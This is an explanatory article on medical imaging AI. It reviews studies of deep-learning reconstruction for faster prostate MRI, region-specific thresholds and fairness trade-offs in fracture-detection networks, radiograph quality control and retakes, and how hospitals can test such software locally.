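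Prostate MRI provides the best evidence that better-looking images are not necessarily more useful. An MRI scanner measures an image's spatial frequencies line by line. Skipping lines makes the scan faster, but software must then reconstruct the image from incomplete data. In *Assessing deep learning reconstruction for faster prostate MRI*, van Lohuizen, Roest and colleagues (2024) removed lines from the T2-weighted scans of 1,535 patients at three Dutch hospitals to simulate scans four and eight times as fast. They reconstructed the images with a simple calculation and with a neural network, then ran a separate cancer-detecting network on the images of 306 test patients.

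The table shows how closely the images matched the full scans, measured by SSIM, and how well the network detected lesions. The lesion score combines the network's sensitivity at different numbers of false alarms per patient, and higher is better.

| Scan | SSIM, simple / neural network | Lesion score, simple / neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Full scan | 1 | 1.58 |
| Four times as fast | 0.68 / 0.78 | 1.29 / 1.33 |
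| Eight times as fast | 0.51 / 0.67 | 0.95 / 1.12 |

Reconstruction with a neural network significantly improved SSIM at both speeds, but did not significantly improve lesion detection (*p* = 0.37 and 0.067), which stayed well below the level on full scans. At four times the speed, the patient-level AUROC was 0.78, compared with 0.87 on full scans. Sensitivity was 84% on both, but specificity fell from 75% to 54%. In one case, the reconstruction produced a small break in the brightness of the prostate, which the detector marked as a lesion, though it had not marked one there on the full scan.

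Some of the accuracy loss may come from the detector's unfamiliarity with reconstructed images. The researchers did not retrain it on them because it might have learned to overlook the errors that reconstruction introduces. They also used radiologists' readings of the full scans as the reference standard, which favours the full scans.

In a later study, *Diagnostic assessment of artificial intelligence reconstruction on accelerated prostate MRI* (van Lohuizen, Fransen and colleagues, 2026), eight radiologists read the scans of 120 patients. To imitate a scan three times as fast, the researchers kept only one of the three repeat measurements that a scanner normally averages, which raises the noise by a factor of √3, or about 1.7. To imitate a scan six times as fast, they also removed half the lines of data. Reconstruction software then processed the data.

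The radiologists rated the accelerated images at both speeds at least as highly as the full scans, and rated those at three times the speed significantly sharper. But the radiologists' AUROC fell from 0.86 with the full scans to 0.82 and 0.80 with the accelerated images. The drop was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.08), but only 25 patients had significant cancer, so the study could easily have missed a real loss. When the radiologists also used diffusion-weighted images, which the team had not accelerated, the AUROCs were 0.88, 0.86 and 0.85.

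*Prostate MRI Using Deep Learning Reconstruction in Response to Cancer Screening Demands* (Ursprung, Agrotis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 33 studies and similarly found that detection networks trained on ordinary scans did worse on reconstructed T2-weighted images, while radiologists were less affected. The review includes the 2024 study by van Lohuizen and colleagues, so its conclusion is not independent evidence.

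One possible solution is to train the reconstruction for diagnosis rather than image appearance. In *End-to-end prostate lesion segmentation and detection from undersampled diffusion-weighted MRI*, Rotkopf, Schlimbach and colleagues (2026) trained a reconstruction network together with one that outlines lesions, so that errors in the outlines also changed the reconstruction. The 269 examinations included 64 with a lesion that a radiologist considered highly suspicious. In simulated scans eight times as fast, the average Dice score between the jointly trained networks' outlines and the radiologist's was 0.22, versus 0.14 with a standard reconstruction method.

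The better outlines did not help identify which patients had a suspicious lesion. The joint network's AUROC fell from 0.75 on full scans to 0.63 on accelerated ones, almost the same drop as with a simple fixed reconstruction (0.76 to 0.64). The researchers scored each patient by the total volume of predicted lesions, and a different score might have made better use of the outlines. Still, the results suggest that training for the task recovers only part of what the faster scan loses.

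In *Mind the Detail*, Morshuis, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) found that reconstruction networks can leave out abnormalities, particularly small and rare ones. Many different images fit the same incomplete measurements, and a network tends to produce one that resembles its training scans. They therefore generate several images that are all consistent with the measurements, to uncover lesions that the first may have missed. A lesion in one of these alternatives does not prove that the patient has one, but it means that the scan cannot rule it out.

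Evidence on enhanced bone radiographs is less consistent. Contrast enhancement lowered the accuracy of the scaphoid CNN. But Shah and colleagues report that the accuracy of Htun and Tun's networks on MURA elbow images rose from 62% to 72% after contrast enhancement. Other networks are about 85% accurate on MURA elbows without it, so the gain may mostly reflect a weak starting point.

### A threshold for each region

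Changing the threshold for one region is the cheapest remedy, because it needs no new training. If the network's probabilities are accurate, the best threshold depends only on the harm caused by each kind of error. Flagging an image is worthwhile when the probability of disease is above

C_false / (C_false + C_miss),

where C_false is the harm of a false alarm and C_miss is the harm of a missed case. If a miss is four times as harmful, the threshold should be 0.2. It would be the same for every region unless the harms differ, for example because a missed hip fracture is more dangerous than a missed finger fracture.

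Separate thresholds are also useful when the probabilities are wrong in one region. In MURA, 26% of the hand studies used for training are abnormal, compared with 40% in the public test set. If abnormal hands look the same in both sets, a network trained without any correction would underestimate the odds of an abnormality in the test set by a factor of (0.40/0.60) / (0.26/0.74), or about 1.9. A score of 0.35 would then correspond to a true probability of about 0.5, so lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.35 would correct for the difference.

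Changing the threshold reduces missed cases only by adding false alarms. To match the sensitivity of Shah and colleagues' elbow network, their hand network would have to reduce its missed abnormal images from 101 to about 40. Its false alarms would then rise from 14 to about 128, or 47% of the normal images, according to a rough estimate from bell curves fitted to its AUROC and observed error rates. The elbow network raised false alarms on 8% of normal images.

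Setting a threshold for one region also requires labelled cases from that region. If a developer chooses the threshold that catches 90% of 20 rib fractures, the margin of error on that 90% is about 13 percentage points. With 100 fractures, it is about 6 points.

Closing an accuracy gap does not always improve results. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) describes "levelling down", which closes a gap by making the stronger group worse, for example by replacing some of a network's answers with coin tosses. In the invented clinic whose detector found 95% of wrist fractures and 50% of rib fractures, tossing a coin for every wrist would lower wrist sensitivity to about 50%, matching the ribs, without finding any more rib fractures.

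Developers rarely lower performance in the stronger group on purpose. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) explains that they usually look for the most accurate model that satisfies an equality rule, and lowering that performance can be the easiest way to satisfy it. A developer who raised the wrist threshold until wrist sensitivity fell to match rib sensitivity would make the same mistake. The remedy should therefore be judged by the sensitivity and specificity in each region, not by the gap alone.

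### Checking and retaking images

Hospitals can also improve the images. The doctoral thesis *An Intelligent X-ray Assistant* (Mairhöfer, 2026) cites studies in which radiographers rejected 9% to 17% of radiographs. They deleted about 11% more without reporting it, and up to 21% for some examinations, such as knees. Poor positioning caused 76% of the rejections, so software that detected only blur would miss most of the problem.

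Mairhöfer trained networks to detect whether a radiograph shows the anatomy well enough for a diagnosis. The networks were about as accurate as a radiologist for ankles, knees and wrists. The team also installed the software in an emergency X-ray room, where it gave radiographers feedback on images they had just taken. The feedback is useful because radiographers decide whether to repeat an image, and they often judge its quality differently from radiologists.

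A retake exposes the patient to more radiation, so preventing a poor image is better than detecting one. In another experiment, Mairhöfer and his colleagues used depth cameras, which measure the distance to each point of the body, to predict image quality before the exposure. The predictions were almost as accurate as judgements made from the radiographs. The test used preserved human feet, which don't move or feel pain, so it is unclear how well the method would work on injured patients.

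Larger quality-control projects tend to focus on one part of the body. In *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, Selby, González Solares and colleagues (2025) combined conventional software with AI and used images from 39 centres in seven countries. The number of centres is a strength because equipment and habits vary between hospitals. But a tool that checks how well a chest image shows the lungs can't assess whether an ankle is at the correct angle, so each region needs its own criteria and labelled examples.

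Retaking blurred images can narrow the accuracy gap between regions without closing it. In the earlier example of regions A and B, replacing every blurred image with a sharp one would raise sensitivity from 0.920 to 0.95 in region A and from 0.775 to 0.85 in region B, reducing the gap from 0.145 to 0.10.

The gain would also take many retakes. Suppose 1,000 patients have radiographs of region B, 16% of them have a fracture (the share among Rotterdam's rib radiographs), and half of the images are blurred whether or not there is a fracture. Retaking the 500 blurred images would help the network find 12 more of the 160 fractures, or one for about every 42 retakes. At roughly €40 per repeat appointment, the figure Mairhöfer cites, each extra fracture found would cost about €1,700. Retakes would be more worthwhile if they also helped the radiologists, or if the blurred images hid more fractures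 than the example assumes.

### Testing by region at the hospital

Because these remedies may leave a gap, a hospital needs to know how accurate the software is on its own patients, region by region. For some regions, there are too few published studies to substitute for local results. *Artificial intelligence in virtual fracture clinics*, a systematic review, found 39 studies of models built by researchers. Twenty covered the wrist, five covered several regions of the limbs, two covered the foot and one covered the hand. Even on a well-studied region, software can be weak at a particular hospital, as RBfracture was on wrists and hands at one of three hospitals.

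A local test has to be large enough to detect a serious weakness. Suppose a hospital expects 91% sensitivity on wrists but the true figure is 75%. Its test would need about 34 wrist fractures to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Finding 34 rib fractures would take about 210 radiographs at the Rotterdam fracture rate. Testing all 22 regions in the trial of BoneView and its two competitors would take almost 750 fractures, more than twice the number of patients with fractures in that trial. Most hospitals would have to start with the regions they see most often and those where a missed fracture would do the most harm.

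The hospital should test the software on consecutive patients, using the manufacturer's threshold unless it plans to change that threshold. For ribs and other regions where many fractures don't show on radiographs, the reference standard should include CT scans whenever patients have them. Recording image quality and injury type would help explain any weakness, and repeating the test after a software update would show whether that weakness had changed.

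The patients in a local test should match those on whom the hospital will use the software. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* tested a tool on children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a genetic disease that makes bones fragile. The tool was right on 74.8% of examinations, compared with 83.4% for radiologists. Its sensitivity was close to theirs (86% against 88%), but it raised false alarms on 18 of 42 examinations without a fracture, while the radiologists averaged about 10.

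With the tool's help, however, the radiologists' accuracy rose to 90.7% and their false alarms fell to about 5. Software that is less accurate than radiologists can therefore still improve their work, so a hospital should also measure how its own readers perform in each region with and without the software.
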